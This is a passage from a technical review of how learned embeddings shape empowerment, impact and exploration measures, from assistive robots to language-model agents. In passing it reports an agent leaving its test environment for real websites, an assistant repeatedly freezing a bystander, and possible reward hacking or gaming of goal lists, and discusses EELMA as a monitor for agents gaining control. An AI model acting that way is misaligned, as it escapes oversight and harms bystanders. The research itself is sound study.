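The effect appeared in experiments that did not enforce these assumptions. The researchers added noise to three simulated environments (a point in a maze, a walking robot, and a kitchen seen through a camera) and trained METRA, an existing skill-learning method that uses a single representation. When they then changed one input at a time, the learned vector varied roughly 1,000 times more, or better, for control-relevant inputs than for noise inputs. In the maze, larger networks were just as insensitive to the noise, and a linear probe recovered the agent's position almost perfectly.

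This is good evidence that the training discards noise, but weaker evidence about how it treats fragile objects, because the added noise was designed to be irrelevant and the maze state otherwise contained only two coordinates. None of the comparisons involved a small object that the agent could affect but rarely did.

Bastankhah and colleagues prove a result for objects like this under narrower conditions. Suppose x changes deterministically and, for any two values of x, the agent can reach either one in exactly n steps from some shared starting point. A backward representation trained to its optimum on outcomes n steps ahead then gives every value of x its own vector. The vase room meets both conditions with n = 2 if the robot can keep moving, because two moves are enough to reach any of the four states from (0, 0). An encoder trained to this optimum would keep information about the vase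 even though the task reward ignores it, while one trained on bisimulation with the task reward would not. But reaching the optimum requires skills that cover every outcome, and a room with ten vases has 1,024 combinations of broken and intact ones.

When x is partly random, even the two representations together can miss information relevant to control. In the researchers' counterexample, the same actions lead to states H and K with the same probabilities. From either state, one action always leads to J and another always leads to L. A third action leads to J 20% of the time from H and 50% of the time from K. An agent that maximises empowerment never uses the third action, because the outcomes of the other two are easier to tell apart. Distinguishing H from K therefore doesn't help the discriminator, and both representations merge them.

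For example, J and L could be the upper and lower floors of a building, where the two reliable actions are taking the stairs up or down and the third is taking an erratic lift. Someone who can't climb stairs depends entirely on the lift, so H and K differ greatly for that person.

"Irrelevant" in the theorem thus means irrelevant to whoever takes the actions in the training data. A robot that reads both Portuguese and English can treat the same notice in either language as interchangeable, so the language belongs in e. For a person who reads only English, the language belongs in w, because it affects what they can do next. An encoder trained on the robot's control may correctly merge the two notices and then be useless for measuring the person's control. Training on the person's own actions would fix this, but things people care about and can't influence, such as a relative's health, would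 remain in e.

### Estimating the control a person has

An assistant can use the same formula with the person's actions in place of its own, and try to increase the result. This way, the assistant does not need to work out what the person wants. Du and colleagues proposed this in 2020 as "assistance via empowerment" (AvE), which approximates a person's empowerment by simulating random behaviour and measuring the variance of the final states.

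Variance depends on the scale of each coordinate, so AvE can miss a loss of control that an exact calculation in bits would detect. When the person has four equally likely skills and the embedding is (p, 0.01v) without noise, bolting the steel case over the vase halves the person's control in bits but reduces the variance of the final vectors by only one part in 10,000.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the variance with learned representations. They measure *effective* empowerment, the mutual information between a person's actions and later states under the policies that the person and the assistant really follow. Their method trains three encoders:

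- φ(s, a_R, a_H) reads the present state, the assistant's action and the person's action.
- φ′(s, a_R) reads the same things without the person's action.
- ψ(s⁺) reads a later state.

The training is *contrastive*. From a batch of situations and later states, the encoders learn to give a high inner product to each situation and the state that followed it, and a low one to mismatched pairs. After ideal training, φᵀψ is the logarithm of how much more likely a later state is after this situation than in general, up to a constant. The inner product φ′ᵀψ is the same quantity for someone who doesn't know what the person did. The assistant's reward is the difference:

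r = (φ(s, a_R, a_H) − φ′(s, a_R))ᵀ ψ(s⁺)

This reward is high when the person's action made the later state much more likely. Its average is the mutual information, again up to a constant. The reward depends on the later state only through ψ, so two later states that ψ maps to the same embedding get the same reward. If ψ doesn't encode whether a vase is broken, breaking the vase can affect the assistant's reward only by changing how much control the person has over things that ψ does encode.

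Any feature that helps match a later state to the situation before it lowers the contrastive loss, whether or not the person controls it. Wallpaper that differs between episodes is one example. Subtracting the two inner products cancels the wallpaper's contribution, but encoding it may still have used some of the vector's capacity.

Even a perfect ψ would not protect options that a person has but doesn't use. If somebody always walks carefully round the vase, their actions carry no information about its condition, so their effective control over it is zero and the steel case would not reduce it. Channel capacity would fall, because it depends on what a person could do as well as what they normally do. Myers and colleagues chose the effective version because an assistant can collect data only on the behaviour it sees.

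Effective empowerment also provably sets a lower bound on how well people do on average, if the assistant looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that people's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states and that every state remains reachable. Because of the first assumption, the guarantee, like relative reachability, depends on how finely the description divides the world into states. Because of the second, it doesn't cover damage that nobody can repair.

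In tests with simulated people, the method clearly improved on AvE. On a grid where the assistant moves obstacles out of a person's way, the methods did about equally well with two obstacles, although AvE learned faster. With more obstacles, the new method earned much more reward, and AvE did worse than an assistant acting at random. The next test used *Overcooked*, a cooking game for two players, with images as input. The table gives the average reward.

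| Kitchen layout | Contrastive method | Inferring the person's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one episode, the trained assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot. A second pot was nearly full, but adding to the pot the person had chosen gave the person's action more effect.

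These 2024 results show that learned representations made empowerment usable with images. They do not show what information the representations dropped, because the researchers did not vary ψ separately or probe it, and almost everything in these kitchens is part of the cooking task. Myers and colleagues assume that the person and the assistant share one description of the state, and they warn of reward hacking if an assistant can restrict what it observes.

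### When helping one person costs another

Even a perfectly accurate measure of one person's control can miss what happens to everyone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this on small grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that works only for the user. They define the assistant as *disempowering* the bystander if the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over an episode, is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

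The experiment used 400 generated layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. Each assistant had two versions. One was trained to maximise the user's empowerment, and the other to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost control.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
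| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

This definition counts any drop, so an assistant that raised and lowered the bystander's control equally often would also score about 50%. That makes the rates in the first two rows hard to interpret without the size of the losses. The 96% rate is much easier to interpret. The goal-inferring assistant repeatedly froze the bystander for three steps at a time, and Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise interfering with the user's goal. The empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to do this, because its estimate of the user's control already assumed that the bystander moved at random.

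In other layouts the assistant did harm by doing nothing. One bystander started in a corner behind a box. The user's goal never appeared in that corner, so the assistant had no reason to move the box and left the bystander trapped.

The assistants' rewards contained no term for the bystander's control. This omission did not come from a learned embedding, since the bystander's position was part of the grid state. Better features for the user would not have fixed it, and features trained on the user's control could make the problem harder to notice. If a bystander's belongings neither respond to the user's actions nor affect what the user can do, they belong in e. A minimal representation drops them, so nobody could use it to check how the bystander was doing.

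Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the two people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the user-only version had disempowered the bystander, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% and did not change significantly in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward. The method also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes harder as the number of bystanders grows.

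### Listing possible goals instead

Empowerment counts outcomes regardless of whether anyone would want them. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose starting from goals instead. Their robot has an explicit *world model*, which lists the possible states and the probabilities of moving between them. A goal is a set of these states, such as all those in which a vase holds flowers. The robot uses a model of how people pursue goals to estimate how well a person could achieve each of many possible goals. It doesn't try to learn which goal the person has.

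Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the formula from a list of axioms. Let C(s, g) be the discounted probability that a person who starts in state s and pursues goal g will reach it. The person's power is

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

where the sum is over all possible goals and ζ is greater than 1. Someone who can achieve any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. With ζ = 2, the value they favour, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes, is worth nothing, since 4 × (½)² = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0.

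Because the formula includes a model of human behaviour, it can detect losses of power that channel capacity does not. A robot that maximises empowerment would offer a person as many options as possible. Under the new measure, too many options reduce power because people start choosing badly. The best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β describes how reliably the person picks the best option. For β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is about 19. A robot that maximises the new measure also has a reason to check before acting on a command. In an example where a person makes a mistake 10% of the time, it asks for confirmation once.

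To deal with bystanders, Heitzig and Potham combine the power of different people in a way that gives most weight to those with least:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum is over people, and ξ is a positive number. Suppose ξ = 1 and a user and a bystander have 1 bit of power each, so P is 0. If the robot takes away the bystander's only bit, P falls below 0 however much power it gives the user. The total therefore protects people with few options, provided that the world model includes them and the robot has goals listed for them.

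*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, November 2026) proves how this measure relates to empowerment through *goal revelation*, the mutual information between a person's goal and the sequence of states that follows. If people usually achieve their goals, an observer can usually infer those goals from the outcomes, so high power guarantees a minimum amount of goal revelation. Goal revelation cannot exceed empowerment, because a person's goal can influence the world only through their actions.

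Neither step works in reverse. For example, a person might have four possible goals and three moves. Under one robot policy, the person can reach any of the goals but cannot operate a board of seven switches. Under a second policy, the switches work but the way to every goal is blocked. The switches offer eight choices at each step (flip one of the seven, or flip none), which makes 8³ = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The first policy allows only 13, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore choose the second policy and leave every goal out of reach. This is the same problem as with the 100 specks of dust, and a more detailed representation would make it worse by counting more switches.

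In the second example, which returns to swapped controls, a person has two goals and achieves the chosen one 90% of the time. If someone swaps the controls so that pursuing either goal produces the other, goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits while the chance of success falls from 90% to zero, and only the goal-based measure detects this loss. These examples are deliberately extreme, but the measures also disagreed in random environments where neither problem could occur. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in only 57.8% of those environments.

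### The choice moves into the goal list

People can read a list of goals, unlike a learned embedding, so someone who notices that the list contains nothing about the vase can add a goal. But the list determines what the measure can detect, much as φ does. Suppose there is no discounting and the goals in the vase room are "be on the left" and "be on the right". A person who can move freely has 1 bit of power both before and after the steel case goes on, as with φ(p, v) = p. If each combination of position and vase state is a separate goal, the person's power falls from 2 bits to 1 when the case goes on.

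Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to at least one goal. This requirement doesn't solve the problem, because "left" and "right" together already cover all four states. They acknowledge in an appendix that any chosen set of goals can distort the measure, for instance if it divides some goals into many more variations than others.

They consider avoiding the choice by making every state a goal, but then the result depends on how the world model divides the world into states. Suppose again that an intact vase can stand in any of nine places. If the world model has a single state for "broken", smashing the vase reduces the number of attainable goals from ten to one, and the owner loses 3.3 bits. If it distinguishes 90 arrangements of the shards, and the owner can produce all of them by sweeping, the number falls from 99 to 90 and the owner loses only 0.14 bits. Heitzig and Potham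 had already rejected single-state goals for complex settings in 2025, partly because such goals cause problems when someone refines the world model.

A robot that maximises this kind of power may also benefit from a bad list of goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that it can game the choice of goals, and they do not claim that any of the three measures is a safe objective by itself. Heitzig and Potham warn that training the world model, setting its level of detail and choosing the goals could all produce convenient but inaccurate results, which they compare to wishful thinking.

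The world models in these papers are small enough to write out by hand. For larger settings, Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the possible goals from language models' learned representations of states and human goals. A goal about the vase could then be missing because an encoder had merged the states the goal was meant to distinguish, and reading the list of goals would no longer be enough to find out why.

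## Measuring the power of language-model agents from text

A language-model agent that browses websites or calls software tools reads text at each step and writes its next action as text. Nobody has a list of the agent's possible states, so its empowerment can't be calculated exactly. Song and colleagues estimate it from transcripts using a method called EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents). They want to measure general ability without a list of tasks, and the measure might also flag moments when an agent gains unusual control. Because EELMA compares states through a text encoder, its estimate misses any difference between states that the encoder represents identically.

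### From transcripts to bits

EELMA estimates effective empowerment with the contrastive method that Myers and colleagues used for assistants, applied here to the agent's own actions. Each training example consists of an observation o, the action a that the agent wrote in response, and an observation o₊ from a random number of steps later. The estimate takes four steps:

1. A pretrained encoder turns each text into a vector, and a small network reduces that vector to 32 numbers.
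2. A network φ reads the present observation, either alone or added to the action's vector. A second network ψ reads the later observation.
3. Contrastive training fits both networks, with later texts from other transcripts as the mismatched pairs.
4. The estimate is the average difference between the score with the action and the score without it:

Ê = E[φ(o, a)ᵀψ(o₊) − φ(o)ᵀψ(o₊)]

Ideally, this average equals the mutual information. In practice, each score also contains an error that depends on the observation, and the first score's error also depends on the action. The errors cancel only if their averages match, which training on limited samples does not guarantee.

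The calculation uses no goals or rewards. Song and colleagues also train the encoder on the transcripts through a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a network whose original weights stay frozen. This training favors information that helps match a later text to what came before it. A difference that the original encoder blurred can therefore become clearer if it appears often enough in the transcripts and affects what follows.

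### Small games with known answers

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on two games small enough for them to check its estimates. In one, an agent moves around a five-by-five grid that contains boxes. In the other, the Tower of Hanoi, it moves four disks between three rods, which allows 81 arrangements. They calculated reference values for empowerment by counting transitions between the games' true states. EELMA's estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with these values. For example, an agent that could push the boxes around had more empowerment than one shut between two squares, which had very little.

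Next, a language model reworded the observations so that many different sentences described the same state. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) per state, in bits.

| Method | Grid world | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| EELMA, fixed wording | 0.056 | 0.158 |
| EELMA, varied wording | 0.048 | 0.127 |
| Counting strings, varied wording | 0.302 | 0.438 |

Counting fails because it treats each rewording as a new state. EELMA appears to lose nothing to paraphrase, but the evidence for this is good only in the grid world and is doubtful for the Tower of Hanoi. In the grid world, EELMA estimates 0.155 bits against a true value of 0.134. For the Tower of Hanoi, an appendix gives a true average of 0.295 bits, while EELMA's estimate falls from 0.223 with fixed wording to 0.025 with varied wording. An average that is 0.27 bits too low implies a typical error of at least 0.27 if both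 figures weight the states alike, so the error of 0.127 could not describe the same estimates.

The problem with the disks may come from the rewording rather than the encoder. A small language model did the rewording, and it sometimes called disk 3 "the third ring" and disk 4 "quadruple". If a rewording loses the arrangement of the disks, no encoder can recover it from that observation. The experiment does not show whether the rewording lost the arrangements or the encoder merged them.

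### Websites and passwords

WebArena is a set of working copies of websites on which agents carry out realistic tasks. Song and colleagues ran four language models on a code-hosting site, a copy of the forum Reddit, an online shop and the shop's administration pages. On three of the sites, estimated empowerment correlated at 0.83 to 0.94 with discounted reward, which gives more credit for finishing quickly. There was no clear relationship in the shop. They suggest that shop tasks, such as finding the price range of a photo printer, depend more on reasoning about numbers than on reaching the right page.

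Four models per site is a small sample. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, which could easily arise by chance with so few points, though the best of five simpler measures reached only 0.16. On the Reddit tasks, OpenAI's o3 completed more than GPT-4o (17.1% against 14.2%) but had lower estimated empowerment (0.39 against 0.71 bits), partly because it was slower. Yet o3 also had slightly lower estimated empowerment than GPT-4o-mini, despite earning about twice the discounted reward.

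The test most relevant to safety involved passwords. Song and colleagues switched off the automatic log-in to the shop's administration pages, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o with a one-step memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials averaged 0.268 bits and typing invalid ones −0.094, a statistically significant difference. Nobody had designed the measure to treat logging in as important. Most of the evidence came from passwords, since there were only 22 invalid usernames and the difference for usernames was not significant.

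An action's true value cannot be negative, because it measures how far the action shifts the probabilities of later states. The average estimate for invalid credentials is therefore at least 0.094 bits too low, which is about a quarter of the gap between valid and invalid entries. Song and colleagues attribute negative values to limited samples and approximation error, and recommend treating them with caution.

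Logging in is also easy for a text encoder to detect, because it replaces a short form with an administration panel. An agent can gain as much power through a much smaller change in the text, such as its role on an account page switching from "viewer" to "owner". If the encoder gave both versions of that page the same embedding, EELMA could detect the change only from later pages, and only if the agent used its new rights before the transcript ended.

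### Wandering agents and varied error messages

On the Reddit tasks, Qwen2.5-32B had higher estimated empowerment than its poor performance would suggest. In 43 of 106 runs, it left the test copy of Reddit and went to outside websites, most often the real Reddit. These visits exposed it to many different pages unrelated to its task, and its estimated empowerment rose.

The encoder was accurate here, since the agent's actions determined which pages it saw and the pages did differ. The result is misleading as a measure of ability, but someone monitoring agents might want an alarm when one leaves its test environment.

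A different failure appeared in τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer-service requests by calling software tools. On the airline tasks, empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 bits for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.71 for 7 billion and 0.74 for 32 billion. On the retail tasks, where the models completed only 3% to 7% of the tasks, the order reversed. The smaller models invented many invalid tool calls that each produced a different error message, and EELMA counted this variety as control.

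Suppose an agent picks one of four nonexistent tools with equal probability, and each error message repeats the tool's name, so the message identifies the action. If the embedding distinguishes the four messages, the agent's measured control is 2 bits, even though the shop's records are the same whichever tool it calls. If the embedding merges the messages, the measured control is 0 bits.

Here the embedding keeps a difference that does not matter, which is the opposite error to a blind spot. EELMA's training encourages this error because a message that quotes the agent's action is very easy to match to that action. Merging all error messages would fix the retail result but risk hiding real changes in what the agent can do. "Account locked after three attempts" describes such a change, and it would be merged with "Tool not found".

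### How much the encoder affects the estimate

In two appendices, Song and colleagues changed the encoder or how they trained it, using the grid world with varied wording. The table gives the typical error per state.

| Encoder | Parameters | Training | Error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-Small-v2 | 33 million | Adapter | 0.054 |
| E5-Base-v2 | 110 million | Adapter | 0.045 |
| MiniLM-L6-v2 | 22 million | Adapter | 0.034 |
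| E5-Small-v2 | 33 million | None (frozen) | 0.107 |
| E5-Small-v2 | 33 million | Last two layers, or all of them | Training collapsed |

With a frozen encoder, the typical error is about 80% of the true average of 0.134 bits that EELMA estimates, and the adapter roughly halves that error. The differences between encoders are harder to interpret because three reported results for E5-Small with an adapter varied by almost as much as the gap between E5-Small and E5-Base, with errors from 0.048 to 0.056 bits. The smallest encoder had the lowest error, so size alone does not determine accuracy.

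None of this tests whether an encoder merges two observations that differ by one consequential word or number. The average error could stay low even if the encoder merged two rare states. The grid world gives some evidence that the encoder distinguishes numbers, because its observations differ mainly in their coordinates, and an encoder that ignored digits could not have produced accurate estimates. But those observations are a sentence long, and the agents visited the same few positions repeatedly. For WebArena, where a page can run to thousands of words, Song and colleagues used a different encoder, E5-Mistral-7B, and had no true values to check it against.

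### Negation, swapped roles and numbers

Other researchers have tested text encoders, including some that Song and colleagues used, for this kind of merging. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes the problem to encoders learning what words mean from the words around them. Opposites such as "open" and "closed" appear in similar contexts, so they tend to get similar vectors.

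In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) reports that E5-Base-v2 gave the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a similarity of 0.94 to a close paraphrase and 0.97 to its negation. Across all the encoders in the study, a sentence was closer to its negation than to a roughly equivalent sentence in about 52% of cases. When the equivalent sentence was a very close match in meaning, the encoders placed it closer than the negation 77% of the time.

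Encoders have similar trouble when a sentence swaps who did what to whom. In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) automatically altered sentences, for example changing "the snake bites the tiger" to "the tiger bites the snake". They then tested how often 29 encoders placed the altered sentence at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase. This happened for 21% of role swaps, 29% of negations and 31% of replacements of a word with its opposite.

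*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, found a different order of difficulty. It compared English sentences with translations in more than 275 languages, and negation was the easiest change for encoders to detect. The two results do not settle which change is hardest, because the encoder had to match a sentence to its translation in the later test and to a paraphrase in the earlier one. Accuracy also fell by about 16% when the altered sentence was part of a paragraph. If this pattern continues at greater lengths, a single changed word on a long web page would be even harder to detect.

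*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether encoders could match questions such as "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?" to the correct one of two answers that differed only in the figure (220 or 180). With whole numbers up to 999, E5-Mistral-7B was correct 51.5% of the time and MiniLM-L6 50.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most models did better when the researchers removed the surrounding financial language, so the context seems to obscure the number.

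EELMA may still be able to detect numbers even if its encoder fails the stock question. That question requires an encoder to place "above 200" closer to 220 than to 180, which is harder than giving 220 and 180 different vectors. MiniLM-L6 performed at chance on this test, but after Song and colleagues trained an adapter for it, it produced the most accurate estimates in the grid world, where the coordinates matter.

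Other evidence suggests that encoders often retain these differences but give them little weight, like the vase coordinate in (p, 0.01v). Cao measured how much each coordinate of the vector helped place paraphrases closer than negations. Giving more weight to the helpful coordinates substantially improved the results without changing the encoder. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports something similar for encoders that match text to images. Adding "not" shifted the text vector in a fairly consistent direction, by 31% of the vector's length, but the similarity score did not use this shift.

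*The Sound of Absence* (2026) also found that encoders used to match text to sounds were better at preserving which sounds a sentence mentioned than which of them it negated. The equivalent error with an agent's transcript would be confusing "backups on, logging off" with "backups off, logging on".

EELMA can correct some of this because it learns its own scores instead of using the encoder's similarities directly. But it only learns to use differences that help predict later text in the transcripts. If an agent's role changes from "viewer" to "owner" once in a thousand runs, learning to separate the two would barely improve its predictions. Paired-change tests, which alter one detail and measure how far the vector moves, could check this directly, but the EELMA experiments did not include any.

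### Using next-token probabilities instead

Asking a language model to estimate empowerment directly avoids the need for distances between embeddings. Song and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the definition of empowerment and a summary of the transitions from each state, and its scores were 10 to 25 times too high. However, they asked for a score from 0 to 10 rather than a number of bits, so this comparison reveals little about how well the model judged control.

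Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, use a language model's probabilities instead. They measure the power of a person, a programmer whose assistant suggests code. The programmer's action is the next token, a word or piece of a word, and the state is the program so far. Effective empowerment then has a simple upper bound:

I(next token; future text | text so far) ≤ H(next token | text so far)

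The right-hand side is how uncertain the next token is. The estimate of this uncertainty is −log₂ π̂(next token | text so far), where π̂ is the probability that an ordinary language model assigns to the token the programmer typed. If the token was easy to predict, typing it gave the programmer little influence over the program.

To train the assistant, the researchers choose a random point in a finished program and find the longest stretch of following code whose total surprise stays below a threshold η. The assistant learns to write that stretch and then stop. The stretch must have a probability of at least 0.80 when η = 0.32, and at least about 0.06 when η = 4, the value they used in a study with real programmers. The assistant therefore writes the predictable code and leaves the less predictable choices to the programmer.

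A small Llama model trained this way helped a programmer simulated by another language model solve 17.6% of competition problems, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative. In the study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit. Participants accepted 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and deleted less of the code they accepted. The trained assistant's suggestions were also about half as long and less frequent, which may account for some of the preference.

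This approach cannot merge "keep" with "delete" as outcomes, because they are different tokens with separate probabilities. The drawback is that it doesn't merge any outcomes. If the future state is the full text of the program, it includes every token the programmer typed, so the upper bound is exact and any unpredictable choice counts as control. If both choices are equally hard to predict, choosing between "count" and "total" as a variable name adds as much measured control as choosing whether to keep or delete a file.

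Predictable choices can also be important. Suppose the language model is 95% sure that a programmer will write a line that overwrites an old file. That line carries only about 0.07 bits of surprise, so the assistant learns to write it for the programmer, who may accept it without thinking. A measure of surprise can't give this line more weight than a routine import statement.

The probabilities also depend on vectors inside the language model, which may give too little weight to an earlier word such as "not". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models repeated the same answer in 37% to 71% of cases when the question was negated, such as answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" The study tested questions and answers, so the rate for code could be quite different. But an assistant with the same weakness might suggest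 deleting the backups just after the programmer wrote a comment saying not to delete them.

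## Exploration bonuses that reward change in an embedding

If an impact penalty ignores the vase, the robot breaks it and completes its task, and nothing obvious goes wrong. Researchers can notice the same flaw in an exploration bonus when it lowers the robot's score. Suppose the vase contains a key that the task requires. A robot whose bonus ignores the vase has no incentive to break it, so it rarely finds the key and its score stays near zero.

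Partly for this reason, exploration researchers have compared embeddings more often than researchers studying impact or power have. But a low score shows that an embedding omits information only if the task depends on that information. If the vase is empty, a robot that ignores it may well explore more efficiently than one that doesn't.

### Paying for surprise and paying for change

In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues proposed a *curiosity* reward, which pays an agent for failing to predict the consequences of its actions. A network f predicts the next state's embedding from the present embedding and the action, and the bonus is proportional to its squared error:

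r_curiosity = ‖f(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖²

As f learns, familiar places stop paying and the agent moves on. RIDE, the method of Raileanu and Rocktäschel, pays for the size of the change instead:

r_RIDE = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N(s′)

Here N(s′) is the number of times the agent has visited s′ in the current episode. Without this division, the agent could earn the full bonus repeatedly by moving back and forth between two states with distant embeddings.

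Suppose the robot in the vase room can also knock the vase over with a broom without moving. If φ keeps everything, the robot earns 1 for the first use of the broom, 1 for the long route and √2 (about 1.41) for the straight route. If φ keeps only position, the robot earns 1 for either route and nothing for using the broom.

Both methods train φ with inverse dynamics. Pathak and colleagues wanted the embedding to keep what the agent can control and what can affect the agent, but Rakelly and colleagues proved that inverse dynamics guarantees neither. *CIG* (2026), an exploration paper, describes the embedding as keeping only what the agent's actions can affect, but the embedding may not keep all of that either.

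Ivashkov and colleagues note that the curiosity method trains its encoder only on the inverse-dynamics loss. RIDE also trains its encoder on the error in predicting the next embedding, which pushes the encoder to drop whatever is hard to predict. Raileanu and Rocktäschel do not train φ on the reward, because the agent could then increase its bonus just by moving the embeddings further apart.

Methods with similar embeddings can still explore very differently. Raileanu and Rocktäschel trained agents on bonuses alone in randomly generated mazes with ten rooms. The RIDE agent explored every room, while the agent with the curiosity bonus got no further than the second. They trained φ in much the same way for both agents, so most of this gap probably comes from the bonus formula, including the visit count.

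### Four embeddings in video games

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They argued that a good embedding should be compact, sufficient and stable. A compact embedding has few dimensions and leaves out irrelevant detail, and a sufficient one contains all the important information. Stability matters because when the embedding changes, the reward changes too, which makes the reward harder to learn from. They judged four options as follows.

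| Embedding | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random network, never trained | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Variational autoencoder | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inverse-dynamics features | Yes | Maybe | No |

They compared all four on eight Atari games and Super Mario Bros. Raw pixels performed badly in every game, even though they leave nothing out. They suggest that small, irrelevant details may dominate the prediction error, as the dust did in the vase room. The autoencoder was somewhat unstable and did no better than the random or inverse-dynamics features, so the researchers ran only those two on the full set of Atari games.

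Agents with inverse-dynamics features scored higher than an agent acting at random in 75% of these games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored those with random features in 55% of games, or about 26 out of 48, a margin that could easily arise by chance.

Burda and colleagues suggest that random features did well because they never change and because Atari's graphics are simple enough for a random network to preserve. Random and inverse-dynamics features differed more clearly when agents were moved from one Mario level to another. Both helped on a second daytime level, but only inverse-dynamics features helped on a level set at night. Random features are still used in *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), a collection of games for testing agents, which reduces each patch of 64 pixels to two numbers with a fixed random projection.

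Game scores are an indirect test of an embedding. The agents never received the score as a reward, so they could do well only where the designers had attached points to things that were novel. In Breakout, for example, hitting bricks earns points and creates new patterns. In a few games, the agents scored lower than random play, which could happen even with a perfect embedding if novelty and points were only weakly related.

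### The noisy television

Curiosity also has a problem with truly random outcomes, because the prediction error never disappears, however much the agent learns. The usual example is a television showing random channels, which can keep rewarding the agent for watching. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the problem to bonuses that do not distinguish the agent's ignorance, which experience can reduce, from irreducible randomness in the world.

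Burda and colleagues built this example by putting a television in a nine-room maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically with both inverse-dynamics and random features, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

Inverse-dynamics features should ignore a television that flickers by itself. But when the agent changes the channel, the new picture helps identify the action, so training encourages the encoder to represent it.

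Raileanu and Rocktäschel ran a similar test with a ball that took on a random colour whenever the agent chose a particular action. The ball distracted the curiosity-driven agent but not the RIDE agent. The colour could add to the curiosity-driven agent's prediction error only if its embedding encoded colour, and RIDE's similar embedding may well have encoded it too. RIDE bases its reward on the size of a change, so the colour's unpredictability adds nothing to the reward.

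An agent can prefer noise even when no embedding is involved. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that will ring once or never. When the machine starts, the agent can inspect it to learn whether the alarm will ever ring, but doing so permanently switches off a display. The agent can instead keep the display on and press buttons to produce digits and random colours, according to rules it already knows.

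Inspection gives the agent strictly more information than the display, because the agent can simulate the display but cannot work out the answer about the alarm from any finite period of silence. Yet Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent maximising standard rewards for surprise will always choose the display. So will an agent that maximises empowerment, because the buttons give it control over the digits, and one that maximises a particular count-based bonus over 64 steps or more. These rewards use the raw observations, so a failure to explore does not by itself show that an embedding omits relevant information.

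### When the embedding may have lost the ball

An appendix to *Granger Causal Interaction Skill Chains* (Chuck, Black and colleagues, 2023) describes a failure that seems to involve the embedding. The paper introduces a method for learning skills by detecting when one object affects another, and compares it with RIDE and other methods. The agents received lists of objects and their properties instead of images. They were tested on Breakout and on a task in which a robot had to push a block to a target while avoiding penalty areas.

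Chuck and colleagues suggest that RIDE's embedding quickly came to keep only the information needed to recover the action. The paddle's movement is enough to identify the action in Breakout, as is the gripper's movement in the pushing task. Most of the other objects rarely change and have little connection with any single action. Under random play, the paddle touched the ball only about once every 1,000 steps, and the gripper touched the block about once every 1,500. The table compares the final scores with those of ordinary reinforcement learning without a bonus.

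| Task | No bonus | RIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 85.6 ± 8.3 | 92.5 ± 8.2 |
| Pushing a block | −30 ± 0 | −31 ± 2.2 |

An agent that never touches the block scores −30, so RIDE gave no useful help with pushing it. Breakout is a weak test because agents already played well without a bonus. The appendix mentions a slight negative effect from RIDE, but in Breakout, agents with RIDE averaged slightly higher than agents without a bonus.

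The researchers only speculate that the embedding shrank, and their tables report scores rather than what the embedding contained. They also tried a wide range of weights for the bonus and kept the one that did the least harm. A very small weight would make RIDE behave much like ordinary reinforcement learning, whatever the embedding contained.

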